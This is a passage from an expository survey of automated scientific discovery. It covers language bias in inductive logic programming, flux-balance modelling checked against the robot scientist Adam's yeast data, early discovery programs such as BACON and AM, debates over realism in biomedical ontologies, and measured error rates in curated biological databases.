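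The program also needs a definition of which rules it may consider. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) explains that most ILP systems use a language bias to define their hypothesis space precisely. In Cropper and Morel's system, the language bias consists of one list of the predicates, or relations, that may appear in a rule's conclusion and another of those that may appear in its conditions. Cropper and Dumančić's *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) describes the mode declaration as the most popular form of language bias. Mode declarations also limit how often a predicate may occur in a rule and what types of things it may apply to.

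Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, give an example of a simple rule that a program could not learn. They used poker hands and an established ILP program called Aleph. The background knowledge had three predicates, which record that a hand contains a card, that a card has a suit and that a card has a rank. Aleph had to learn what "one pair" means. An obvious attempt would be this rule, in which ":-" means "if":

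    one_pair(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2),
                      rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).

The rule requires the hand to contain a card C1 and a card C2 of the same rank R. But C1 and C2 can be the same card, so every hand satisfies it, including all the negative examples. The rule needs the further condition that C1 and C2 differ, and Aleph could not introduce that condition by itself. Once someone adds a predicate that contains it, the rule becomes easy to learn:

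    has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2),
                                C1 \= C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).
    one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).

Yu and colleagues also recorded the same hands with five fixed slots for the cards. Aleph then learned six of the nine poker concepts, compared with none before. Each slot holds a different card, so the format supplied the missing condition. The theory was clumsier, though, since "one pair" now took ten rules, one for each pair of slots.

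The choice of examples mattered as well. A full house also contains two cards of the same rank, so the learned rule would wrongly count it as one pair. The rule passed because the negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranked hands.

Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) observed that if a learning program's fixed language is unsuitable, the program may be unable to describe, and therefore to learn, some concepts. They proposed that programs should extend their own languages.

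### Why a system needs some bias

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program whose language can state every possible rule could not generalize at all unless it had some reason to prefer one rule to another.

Suppose a lab tests a yeast strain with and without oxygen on each of two sugars. A rule specifies whether the strain grows in each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. If the strain fails to grow with oxygen on either sugar but grows without oxygen on the first, two of the 16 rules fit the results. They differ only on the untested combination, the second sugar without oxygen, so the three experiments don't determine whether the strain would grow there.

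This holds for any number of conditions. For every rule that fits the data and predicts growth in an untested case, another rule agrees with it everywhere except in that case. The program can reproduce the results it was given, but its predictions for any untested case are evenly split between growth and no growth.

If the program can only use rules in which growth depends on at most one of the two conditions, six rules remain, and the only one that fits the results is that the strain grows whenever oxygen is absent. The program can now predict growth in the fourth combination, but the prediction depends on the restriction as much as on the data. If the strain can't use the second sugar without oxygen, the prediction is wrong, and testing the fourth combination would contradict all six rules and show that the language is too narrow.

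Mitchell's argument doesn't justify any particular restriction. A program could keep all 16 rules but prefer the simpler ones, which would let it generalize and still accept a complicated rule when the data required one. This matters to someone overseeing a discovery system, because further evidence can lead the system to accept a hypothesis it rated unlikely but not one it can't state.

A program that changes its own bias faces the same issue when it chooses the new one. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of methods for choosing biases, treat such a change as a search through possible biases. The program then needs some basis for preferring one language to another.

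### A model that excludes faster growth

A system's assumptions may rule out an outcome that its language can express. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) report such a case in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, where they used Adam's growth measurements to test iND750, a numerical model of yeast metabolism.

The model uses flux-balance analysis, which treats the cell as a network of reactions, each running at some rate, or flux. A program looks for the fluxes that give the fastest growth:

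    maximize c·v, subject to S·v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v is the list of fluxes and c·v is the growth rate. The table S records what each reaction consumes and produces, and S·v = 0 means no metabolite builds up or runs out inside the cell. l and u are the lowest and highest fluxes allowed for each reaction.

To simulate a deleted gene, the modeler sets the flux of the corresponding reaction to zero. Any combination of fluxes possible for the deletion strain is also possible for the normal strain, so the deletion strain's best growth rate can match but never exceed the normal strain's.

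King and colleagues compared these predictions with Adam's 20 deletion strains. By their measurements, 17 strains grew faster than normal yeast in a defined medium and 18 did so in a rich one. Three of the strains show different kinds of mismatch. The figures are the deletion strain's growth rate minus the normal strain's:

| Deleted gene | Defined medium, measured | Defined medium, model | Rich medium, measured | Rich medium, model |
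|---|---|---|---|---|
| YER152C | +0.009 | −0.733 | +0.019 | −0.222 |
| YPR121W (*THI22*) | +0.036 | 0 | +0.025 | 0 |
| YHR163W (*SOL3*) | −0.222 | 0 | +0.005 | 0 |

The model predicted that the strain without YER152C would not grow in the defined medium, but that strain grew slightly faster than normal yeast. For *THI22*, the model predicted no change, which is the fastest growth it can predict for any deletion. It also failed to predict the large slowdown in the strain without *SOL3*.

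The prediction for YER152C also depends on how the model assigns genes to reactions. King and colleagues published simulations that assumed genes sharing a reaction code for parts of a single enzyme complex, so losing any one of them stops the reaction. Adam had concluded that YER152C and two other genes each code for a separate version of the enzyme. If the other two versions can catalyze the reaction, the model should predict no loss of growth. This choice can't explain the strains that grew faster, though, because the model rules out faster growth however the genes are assigned.

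King and colleagues point out that they could have inferred this inconsistency without running a simulation. They also confirmed their results with a second method, minimization of metabolic adjustment, which looks for fluxes close to those of the normal strain. But that method keeps the same limits on the fluxes, so it can't predict growth above the normal strain's maximum either, and its agreement adds little on this point.

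Most of the measured increases in growth are small, and the published table gives no margins of error. The study also compared all 20 deletion strains with the same normal strain. If that strain grew a little slowly for some unrelated reason, nearly all the deletion strains would look fast. The 17 faster strains therefore give some evidence against the model's assumption of maximal growth, but less than 17 independent comparisons would.

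If the increases are real, they may occur because yeast saves resources by not making an enzyme it doesn't need. A standard flux-balance model doesn't count the resources used to make enzymes, so it can't show this saving. Someone who looked only at the simulations would see a zero for *THI22* and might conclude that losing the gene makes no difference.

Adam's formal records made it easier to notice the problem. The figures for the rich medium came from a preparatory stage that played no part in Adam's original conclusions, but LABORS had recorded it anyway. The new study also stated its hypotheses in a form that left the direction open:

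    difference_growth(delta_YER152C, wt)

This means only that the strain without YER152C grows differently from the normal strain, or wild type ("wt"). Either faster or slower growth would support it.

### How much did the designers of BACON and AM supply?

Critics of early discovery programs argued that the designers had done the hardest part by choosing how to represent the problem. Much of the debate concerned BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues began in the 1970s. BACON looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. It stopped when a combination stayed constant.

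BACON's route to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P), needs only three steps. The planets here are invented and their data contain no errors:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

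Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that BACON skipped high-level perception, the process of organizing raw information into a useful description. Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* reproduces their passage on Kepler, who had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. They wrote that BACON worked only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data". Someone had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare.

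Chalmers and colleagues rejected the possible defense that a separate program could prepare the representation and pass it to BACON, arguing that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle. Their criticism of BACON doesn't require so strong a claim, because the program's success can depend on a well-chosen table whether or not another program could have produced it. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) repeats the weaker point about STAHLp, a related program, arguing that its modelers chose only relevant data and organized them so that its methods could easily find the answer.

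Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that this later version of BACON could define theoretical terms itself and discover which variables were irrelevant. It rediscovered versions of the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law, among others. But it built its new terms from the variables it received, so it could not add a measurement that nobody had put in the table.

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat introduced in 1976, seemed to go further because it invented mathematical concepts. It represented concepts as LISP code and made new ones by modifying that code. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM arrived at numbers. AM began with a test of whether two lists are equal and generalized it to a test of whether they have the same length. It then replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical.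 A list of three Ts could now stand for the number three. AM went on to find prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

Lenat next tried to make AM discover new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Applying the same kinds of code changes to useful heuristics nearly always produced useless ones. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's earlier success to a deep relationship between LISP and mathematics. A small change to the code for a mathematical concept often gave another meaningful concept, which was usually not true for heuristics. He therefore gave AM's successor, also named EURISKO, a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labeled parts. He reports that simple changes to heuristics then usually produced meaningful variants.

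*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) examined where the meaning in such discoveries comes from. Haase found that some of it came from Lenat himself. AM had produced lists of Ts with interesting properties, but Lenat connected them to numbers by giving them that name. The procedure that created the lists could not work on its own results, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program has to produce concepts in a form from which it can build further concepts.

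The evidence for this account of AM is limited. Lenat's change of language seemed to help with heuristics, which supports his explanation, but he designed both the program and the new language. In a 1987 post, the computer scientist Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. A direct test would have changed only the language in which AM represented concepts, while keeping its heuristics and mathematical starting point the same.

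### Can a program change its own language?

ILP researchers call one approach predicate invention: the program defines a new predicate and then uses it in its rules. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that knows only "mother" and "father" and has to learn "grandparent". It can invent a predicate for someone who is either a mother or a father:

    inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
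    inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
    grandparent(X, Y) :- inv(X, Z), inv(Z, Y).

People would call the invented predicate "parent". The program could have defined "grandparent" without it by writing four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. Here the invention shortens the theory, which can matter a great deal when a program must search millions of possible rules. In the poker example, by contrast, the new predicate supplied a condition that Aleph could not otherwise use.

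Yu and colleagues' system, ADVENT, automates such additions. A large language model proposes new predicates from examples, and Prolog runs each one to show which positive and negative examples it matches. The language model can then revise its proposal, for up to three rounds in all, before Aleph searches for rules. In one trial, the model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. Prolog showed that this also matched negative examples, and the model then identified the repeated ranks.

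Yu and colleagues disguised the poker hands as trains, so that the language models could not simply recall the rules of poker. They tested seven models on nine concepts, with five runs each, and counted a trial as a success only if the system found the correct rule:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, without fixed card slots | 0% |
| With predicates proposed by a language model | 58% |
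| With the language model criticizing its own proposals | 73% |
| With proposals checked in Prolog | 80% |

The last three methods also let the system reuse predicates from earlier tasks. Without reuse, success with the Prolog check fell from 80% to 67%. The improvement over Aleph alone is clear evidence that a program can overcome some limits of its original language. But these were small problems with known answers, and somebody had already recorded the rank and suit of every card. Several of the models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

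Inventing new predicates is not always enough for a system to reach an accurate theory. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) tested programs on networks in which one item's state depends on a numerical score two or more links away. Without predicate invention, the programs failed on all but the simplest task. With it, they found the right pattern of links but still predicted poorly because they could not set the numerical threshold. Setting the threshold required a second program, designed to solve numerical constraints.

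An invented predicate also needs interpretation. The name "parent" for "inv" suggests more than the predicate's two defining rules, much as "Numbers" suggested more than AM's lists of Ts. Readable names chosen by a language model make rules easier to check, but a reader may trust the name and overlook the definition. Whether such a predicate belongs in a shared ontology depends partly on whether ontology terms have to refer to things that exist.

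Other systems change the variables in which they look for laws. Some phenomena follow a simple law only in suitable coordinates, as a planet's motion looks simpler when measured from the sun than from the earth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes work by Champion and colleagues in which a neural network learns the coordinates while another part of the program looks for a short equation in them. But the search draws on a library of mathematical terms, which is itself a form of language bias.

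AI-Hilbert, another system in King's survey, can also check its assumptions. It searches for equations that agree with both the data and a set of background axioms, and it can identify axioms that are inconsistent with the rest. A similar check might help with cases like the flux-balance model, where the vocabulary was adequate but an assumption excluded what Adam had measured.

King reports that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model changed how this geometry problem was represented by using an unexpected connection to algebraic number theory, although people had already developed that branch of mathematics.

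King still considers it unresolved how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify. The experimental sciences add a difficulty that mathematics doesn't have, because existing data may not be enough to work out what an invented concept refers to. If records of one yeast strain disagree about whether it needs lysine, a program could invent a predicate for a hidden condition that separates the two sets of results, but identifying that condition as oxygen might take a new experiment.

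## What do the disputes over scientific ontologies decide?

A term that a discovery program invents may help that program but be unfit for a shared ontology. Ontology developers disagree about what makes a term fit. Some want every term to stand for a kind of thing that science has shown to exist, while others accept any term that helps researchers describe and analyze data. Much of the argument concerns upper-level ontologies, which contain very general classes such as "process". Developers of specialized ontologies place their own terms under these classes.

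### The rule that every class needs an instance

The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is an upper-level ontology for the sciences, used mainly by biologists and medical researchers. It is based on ontological realism, an approach whose leading advocate is Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *Ontological realism* (2010), Smith and Ceusters ask developers to think of the world as containing particulars and universals. A particular exists only once, like one yeast cell in one flask, while a universal, or type, such as "yeast cell" can have any number of instances. Under this approach, the terms in an ontology should stand for universals.

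BFO has three main categories. Independent continuants are things that last through time, such as cells. Dependent continuants also last through time but exist only in something else, as a headache exists in a person. Occurrents are processes, such as cell division. The three branches of the Gene Ontology follow a similar pattern: cell components, molecular functions and biological processes.

Smith and Ceusters's "principle of instantiation" allows a term only if experiments have shown that it has instances. The Gene Ontology, for example, gained the term "retinol dehydrogenase activity" after researchers showed that molecules with this activity exist. Terms for extinct species qualify too, because past instances count.

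The approach excludes "known allergy", which describes what doctors know rather than a kind of allergy. The Gene Ontology's editors also retired "unlocalized protein complex", because a complex whose location nobody has found isn't a special kind of complex.

### The case for shared rules

Smith and Ceusters defend realism mainly on practical grounds. Research groups that code their data with separate ontologies later struggle to combine the data. They can write mappings between the finished ontologies, but these are often fragile and expensive. Realists would rather have developers agree on rules in advance.

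For example, developers can build the term "blood glucose measurement" from "portion of blood" in an anatomy ontology, "glucose" in a chemistry ontology and "act of measurement" in an ontology of investigations. A reasoner, a program that draws logical consequences from definitions, can then infer where the new term belongs. If chemists later correct the entry for glucose, they only have to do so in one place.

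Strict rules can also prevent errors. A version of SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, listed the drug albumin-bound paclitaxel as a subtype of both albumin and paclitaxel. A program using that entry would conclude that some molecules are both substances, which is impossible.

Smith and Ceusters counted about 75 ontology projects using BFO in 2010. This shows that many developers found it usable, but not that its philosophy is correct or that other rules would have worked less well. Smith and Ceusters compare upper-level standards to traffic laws, since either side of the road works equally well but everyone has to drive on the same one. They write that their method doesn't depend on whether universals really exist.

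The traffic argument supports sharing one upper-level ontology, but it would equally support a rival to BFO with as many users. Smith and Ceusters therefore also compare the ontologies' contents. They object that one rival, SUMO, has its own definitions of biological terms such as "protein", which biologists are unlikely to accept, and that another, DOLCE, covers mythical beings such as leprechauns. Osumi-Sutherland (2010) defends realism on different grounds, arguing that it gives people a way to judge the quality of an ontology made up of scientific assertions.

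### The objection from untested hypotheses

In 2011 Soldatova and Rzhetsky argued that BFO does not suit a central part of science. One of their targets was the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations (OBI), a vocabulary for describing how researchers plan, carry out and report studies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Scientists work with untested, rival and even contradictory hypotheses, and need to exchange them in a form that programs can process.
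2. BFO's rules exclude any class that has no instances in reality.
3. Unconfirmed hypotheses and theories therefore don't exist from BFO's point of view.
4. OBI avoids this problem by classifying a hypothesis as a piece of text, since texts do exist.
5. A piece of text hides the logical content that a program needs to reason with.

A chemistry paper quoted by Soldatova and Rzhetsky illustrates the fifth step. Experts had marked one of its sentences as a hypothesis. The sentence predicts only a minor effect on "the properties we are studying here". A program cannot identify those properties without the rest of the paper.

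The second step is less of an obstacle than it seems. One of Adam's hypotheses was that the yeast gene YER152C codes for the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase. The gene exists, enzymes of that class exist, and genes do code for enzymes, so every term in the hypothesis passes BFO's test. Only the link between this gene and this enzyme is uncertain. If a developer enters that link in an ontology as an ordinary statement, programs will treat it as true, whether or not the developer accepts realism.

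The rule matters more for hypotheses about new kinds of things. In 2010 the usual example was the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted but not yet detected.

The fourth step describes a choice OBI's developers made, which BFO did not require. DDI, the ontology for the robot scientist Eve, was built on BFO and defined a hypothesis as an "information content entity", an assertion that someone intends to test. Such an entity can have both a sentence and a logical formula attached, as hypotheses do in LABORS, Adam's ontology. Soldatova and Rzhetsky regard DDI's definition as a compromise, but it shows that ontologies built on BFO can represent hypotheses as more than text.

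Smith and Ceusters had already addressed the problem of new kinds by applying the principle of instantiation only to reference ontologies, which cover settled science. Developers can put unsettled terms in separate application ontologies with provisional identifiers, and withdraw the terms if the supposed things turn out not to exist. Chemists similarly give a predicted element a provisional name until a laboratory has made it.

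This answer lets a program reason about untested things. It also means that a discovery system's most important terms may be missing from the shared reference ontologies, and that someone has to decide when the science is settled. In *Realism for scientific ontologies* (2010), Dumontier and Hoehndorf point out that it is hard to show whether some kinds of things exist, especially unobservable ones such as elementary particles. They argue that BFO's criterion prevents scientists from communicating their theories unambiguously.

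The two, who signed as Michel and Rob, also asked the OBO Foundry, which coordinates biomedical ontologies, whether it could change its realist criteria. Dumontier, McCusker and colleagues (2014) later described an alternative, the Semanticscience Integrated Ontology (SIO), which has types for real, hypothesized, virtual and fictional objects.

Schulz, Brochhausen and Hoehndorf, in *Higgs bosons, mars missions, and unicorn delusions*, propose a compromise. They place a realist ontology inside a theory written in description logic, a family of formal languages that many ontology programs use. Description logic allows a class to be empty, so a developer can define "Higgs boson" without claiming that any exist. The choice of words still matters, as these two statements about a report show:

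    Report_1: is_about some Higgs_boson
    Report_1: is_about only Higgs_boson

The statement with "some" implies that at least one Higgs boson exists. A program given that statement in 2010 would have inferred the particle's existence from a report about it. The statement with "only" avoids this, but it would also be true of a report about nothing.

### Can an investigation start from a hypothesis?

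Soldatova and Rzhetsky also complained that OBI's definition of an investigation allowed no inputs. OBI had one class for investigations that generate hypotheses and another for those that test them, but a researcher could not record a hypothesis from one investigation as the input to the next.

This was a serious gap for Adam, because each of its cycles started from the hypotheses that had survived the one before. Without a link between cycles, a program could not trace a test back to the work that had suggested it. LABORS and DDI therefore added smaller units of research, such as "trial" and "cycle of study". Soldatova and Rzhetsky proposed only that OBI let an investigation have hypotheses as inputs, not that it adopt all of these units. OBI could make this change and still use BFO, because a recorded hypothesis is something that exists.

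Realism remained influential. In 2020, *Ontologies relevant to behaviour change interventions* still described it as an important principle of good practice. A 2021 case study, *Challenges in Realism-Based Ontology Design*, recommends following the method strictly but finds it hard to apply to scientific theories, partly because theories rarely make claims outside their own field, let alone at BFO's level of generality.

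BFO has changed in response to testing, and in 2010 Smith and Ceusters expected version 2.0 to fix some of its known shortcomings. But continued support for realism doesn't show whether OBI changed its definition of an investigation, so anyone using OBI to record automated research should check whether their release allows a hypothesis as an input.

### Does the philosophy change the models?

Gary Merrill, a philosopher who had built ontology software for a drug company, published a detailed critique of realism in 2010. He agreed with many of Smith and Ceusters's criticisms of older medical terminologies, but he thought developers could avoid those errors by understanding logic, semantics and the philosophy of language, without a theory of universals.

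In one of Merrill's examples, "non-smoker" cannot stand for a universal under the realist rules if "smoker" does. Medical evidence might well show that non-smokers have less heart and lung disease, and Merrill worried that realists would have to reject such a finding because of their philosophy.

Smith and Ceusters replied that "non-smoker" has two meanings. It can mean anything that doesn't smoke, which includes a glass of water. In medicine it means a human who doesn't smoke. A realist can define this second meaning from the universals "human being" and "act of smoking", and can therefore keep the medical finding.

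Some modeling choices do change what a program can infer. Suppose a lab records that it incubated a protein sample for ten minutes:

    was_incubated_for_10_minutes(sample_1)

To a program, this predicate is a single symbol. Without another rule, the program can't infer that anyone incubated the sample at all. Smith and Ceusters recommend describing the incubation as an event with a participant and a duration:

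    instance_of(event_1, incubation)
    participates_in(sample_1, event_1)
    duration(event_1, 10_minutes)

The program can now find every incubated sample, whatever the duration. This advantage comes from representing events, which SUMO also does. A developer can use the same format without believing in universals.

Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, argue that realism makes some models awkward or incomplete. They mainly examine BFO and PATO, an ontology of qualities such as color and length. PATO describes colors by hue, in terms of wavelengths as humans see them. But a petal that looks white to people can have ultraviolet stripes that a bee sees. If curators recorded only "white", a program looking for markings that attract bees would miss the stripes.

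Lord and Stevens would rather say openly that scientists have several models of color, each suited to different uses. They accept that PATO's choice was practical and note that most supposedly realist ontologies make such compromises. Their examples therefore count against strict realism more than against everyday practice.

Lord and Stevens also found an inconsistency in how PATO treats motion. It gave "velocity" as a synonym for "speed", but defined acceleration as a change of velocity in either speed or direction. Under that definition, a cell swimming in a circle at a steady speed is accelerating, but a program that treated velocity and speed as the same would conclude that it isn't. Lord and Stevens blame realism for replacing precise mathematics with English definitions, but a realist could correct this mistake without giving up realism.

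### Ontologies as a form of theory

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli argues in *Classificatory Theory in Data-Intensive Science* (2012) that the Open Biomedical Ontologies, the family of ontologies that the OBO Foundry coordinates, are a form of theory. In *Classificatory Theory in Biology* (2012), she says that a classification becomes a theory when it formalizes and expresses the scientific significance of the things it classifies.

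Unlike an alphabetical list of yeast genes, an ontology that groups the genes by the processes they take part in may meet this condition, because each grouping is a claim about biology that could be wrong. Smith and Ceusters, who start from a different philosophy, also compare a reference ontology to a settled scientific theory.

An ontology is therefore part of a discovery system's background knowledge. If a prediction fails, the cause may be a wrong classification in the ontology rather than the new hypothesis, but a system that never checks its ontology will always attribute the failure to something else.

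### Storing several probabilities for one hypothesis

Scientists can disagree about a hypothesis even when they accept the same data. Soldatova and Rzhetsky propose that ontologies record each expert's prior probability for each hypothesis. The ontologies would also include how each expert arrived at the number and how uncertain it is. They would link each updated probability to the expert and dataset behind it, and show which hypotheses exclude each other.

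Suppose two experts consider whether a certain gene codes for a certain enzyme. Before the experiment, expert A gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and expert B gives it 0.05. Both agree that the observed result had an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

    expert A: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89
    expert B: 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

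If the database stored only the average of the two priors, 0.275, the updated probability would be about 0.75. A system that accepts hypotheses above 0.7 would accept this one, and the record would not show that one expert still thought it unlikely. If the database stored both priors, a reader could see the disagreement and redo the calculation with a different prior.

Soldatova and Rzhetsky say that the priors of competing hypotheses should add up to no more than 1. A total below 1 leaves room for a "something else" hypothesis. But the experts might also disagree about how likely the result was under each hypothesis. Soldatova and Rzhetsky present the scheme as a possible extension of their work and report no test of it.

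### One hypothesis, four kinds of record

Adam's disputed hypothesis that *BCY1* codes for glutaminase can show what these choices mean in practice. A database limited to settled facts would leave the hypothesis out. A text record would contain the sentence "*BCY1* codes for glutaminase". A logical record could look like this:

    hypothesis(h1)
    states(h1, encodes(bcy1, glutaminase))
    status(h1, disputed)

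The "states" line keeps the claim separate from the established facts, so the database can hold contradictory hypotheses without becoming inconsistent. To explore the claim, a program can temporarily add the inner formula to its model, work out the consequences and then remove it. A fourth version adds each expert's prior probability and the evidence used to update it.

| Query | Settled facts only | Text | Logic | Logic with several priors |
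|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hypotheses concern *BCY1*? | Cannot answer | Finds those that use a name in the search | Finds all recorded | Finds all recorded |
| Which genes might code for glutaminase? | Finds only confirmed genes | Must first interpret the sentences | Finds confirmed and proposed genes | Finds confirmed and proposed genes |
| Which nutrients should affect growth if the hypothesis is true? | Cannot answer | Must first turn the sentence into logic | Can answer with a model of metabolism | Can answer with a model of metabolism |
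| Which experts doubt the hypothesis, and on what evidence? | Cannot answer | Can answer only if the text includes this | Cannot answer | Can answer |

The practical difference between text and logic is smaller now than in 2011, because a language model can often turn a sentence into a formula. But that translation is itself a formalization, and someone has to check it.

A system that uses BFO could include all four records, as long as it keeps the hypotheses separate from the reference ontology. The principle of instantiation would matter more if Adam had proposed that *BCY1* codes for an enzyme with an activity nobody had observed. A strict reference ontology would have no class for that activity, but an application ontology could give it a provisional identifier, and SIO could describe it as a hypothesized entity.

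None of this would have led Adam to the rival explanation, that *BCY1* controls a protein kinase, because Adam's model could not represent such control. Adding BFO would not have removed this language bias, because BFO by design leaves such subject matter to specialized ontologies.

### Has changing the upper-level ontology ever changed a conclusion?

The main papers in this dispute don't show that the choice of upper-level ontology has changed a program's conclusions. Smith and Ceusters, Lord and Stevens, and Soldatova and Rzhetsky all argue from examples and from their experience building ontologies. None reports an experiment that changed only the upper-level ontology and compared the results. Tomczak and colleagues found that different versions of the Gene Ontology can change how researchers interpret data, but their finding is about biological terms and annotations, not upper-level classes.

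The Robot Scientist project used two upper-level ontologies. Adam's ontology, LABORS, was based on EXPO, an ontology of experiments, and Eve's, DDI, was based on BFO. But Adam studied yeast genes and Eve looked for drugs, so differences in their results would be weak evidence about the ontologies. Adam's hypotheses about genes came from its metabolic model and sequence searches, neither of which depended much on upper-level classes.

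A 2012 paper, *Proposed actions are no actions*, comes closer to a direct comparison. It uses BioTop, a realist top-level ontology, to remodel an existing pattern for describing actions. A search for all actions will include plans that nobody carried out if the database treats a proposed action as a kind of action, but not if it treats the proposal as information about an action. In the first case, a program that counts completed experiments could get the wrong total unless it also checks each action's status.

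A proper test would run one discovery program under two upper-level ontologies, keeping the data, hypotheses and specialized terms the same. Researchers could then compare the program's answers, its ranking of hypotheses and its choice of the next experiment. They would also need to check that both encodings contained the same information, because a fact lost in conversion could change the result by itself.

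## How accurate are the curated databases?

A discovery system also depends on the accuracy of the records it reads. A curator can misread a paper, enter a fact under the wrong gene or pick a term that the experiment doesn't fully support. Researchers who checked records against the cited papers have reported error rates from under 2% to 45%. They looked at different databases and disagreed about what counts as an error.

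### Ten errors in 633 facts

Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014), in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, checked two databases whose curators are PhD-level biologists. EcoCyc covers the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the *Candida* Genome Database (CGD) covers a group of yeasts that can infect people. Four people checked each database, none of whom worked for the institution that developed it. A web service picked a gene at random, and the checker chose up to five facts on that gene's page that cited a paper. The checker then read each cited paper and recorded whether it contained the fact.

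| | EcoCyc | CGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts checked | 358 | 275 | 633 |
| Errors first reported | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Errors after review | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Final error rate | 1.40% | 1.82% | 1.58% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28–2.79% | 0.36–3.64% | not given |

The intervals are wide because each rate depends on only five errors. Keseler and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 10,000 artificial samples from their results. They resampled whole genes rather than single facts, to match how they had chosen the facts.

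One of the ten errors concerned ArtQ, an *E. coli* protein that is probably part of a complex that carries the amino acid arginine into the cell. A curator had assigned the transport activity to ArtQ alone, although it belongs at most to the whole complex. The annotation's evidence code indicated experimental support, but the cited paper contained no such experiment on ArtQ. A program that read this record would conclude that ArtQ can transport arginine without its partners, and that an experiment had shown this.

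Other errors came from details that were easy to miss. One paper described enzyme activity in both the soluble and membrane parts of the cell, and in a different section identified the soluble protein as Ynk1. The curator did not connect the two passages and gave Ynk1 the wrong location. Another curator overlooked a figure showing the defects of several mutants and relied on a confusing summary in the text.

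The checkers also made mistakes, reporting some errors when the fact was in the cited paper. In four other cases, the cited paper lacked the fact but a different paper supported it. Keseler and colleagues left these four out of the final count because they considered them faulty citations that would not mislead anyone about biology. But they define an error in their abstract as a fact that the cited paper does not contain. Counting the four under that definition gives an error rate of 14 in 633, or 2.2%. This stricter figure is the relevant one for tracing a system's conclusion back to its source.

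The review corrected false alarms, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the facts that checkers had passed. Keseler and colleagues acknowledge that a checker who doesn't know the Gene Ontology (GO) may miss a wrong GO term. The checkers also chose which facts to examine on each page, and may have favored the kinds they understood. The true error rate could therefore be somewhat above 1.58%.

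The study did not count several kinds of error. It ignored omissions, such as when a paper reported two results and the curator entered only one. It accepted vague records even when the paper supported a more specific term, and it accepted records that accurately copied claims later papers had refuted. If a paper on the yeast gene G from the first section had reported the effect of oxygen, a record that left it out could still have passed.

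Low rates of error reports are not good evidence of accuracy either. At an error rate of 1.58%, 100,000 facts would include about 1,600 errors, but EcoCyc received roughly one error report every two months and CGD one or two a year. EcoCyc also had 19 programs that looked for faults such as a nonexistent EC number or a gene position beyond the end of the chromosome. They can't catch an error like the one about ArtQ, because the term was valid but used incorrectly.

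### Were 35% of yeast interaction records wrong?

Five years earlier, *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets* (Cusick, Yu and colleagues, 2009) had reported a much more alarming figure for protein interactions. Many proteins work by binding to others, and several databases collect these interactions from published papers. The study took a random sample of 100 yeast interactions from one such database, BioGRID, drawing only from those that a single paper supported. These made up about three-quarters of BioGRID's curated yeast set.

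Two curators read the paper behind each interaction and scored it independently, and a third settled the few conflicts. They asked five questions. Does the paper contain any support for the interaction? Did the support come from a small-scale experiment? Does the text mention the two proteins together? Did more than one method detect the interaction? Do the proteins probably touch directly? The curators then gave each interaction an overall score:

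| Score | Meaning | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confidence | 35 |
| 1 | The paper mentions the pair but doesn't confirm the interaction by another method | 40 |
| 2 | Several methods support the interaction | 25 |

Cusick and colleagues described the 35 interactions with a score of 0 as incorrectly curated.

Lukasz Salwinski and colleagues, who included database curators, checked the same sample later that year and put the error rate at 4%. They counted a record as wrong only if it departed from the paper, so a record of an interaction that the paper reported on weak or indirect evidence still counted as correct. Keseler and colleagues report that this recheck found 22 errors in 574 records (3.8%) across several databases, and write that it corrected "significant analytical errors" in the earlier estimates. Cusick and colleagues also published an addendum to their article, so the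 35% figure is best read alongside both the reply and the addendum.

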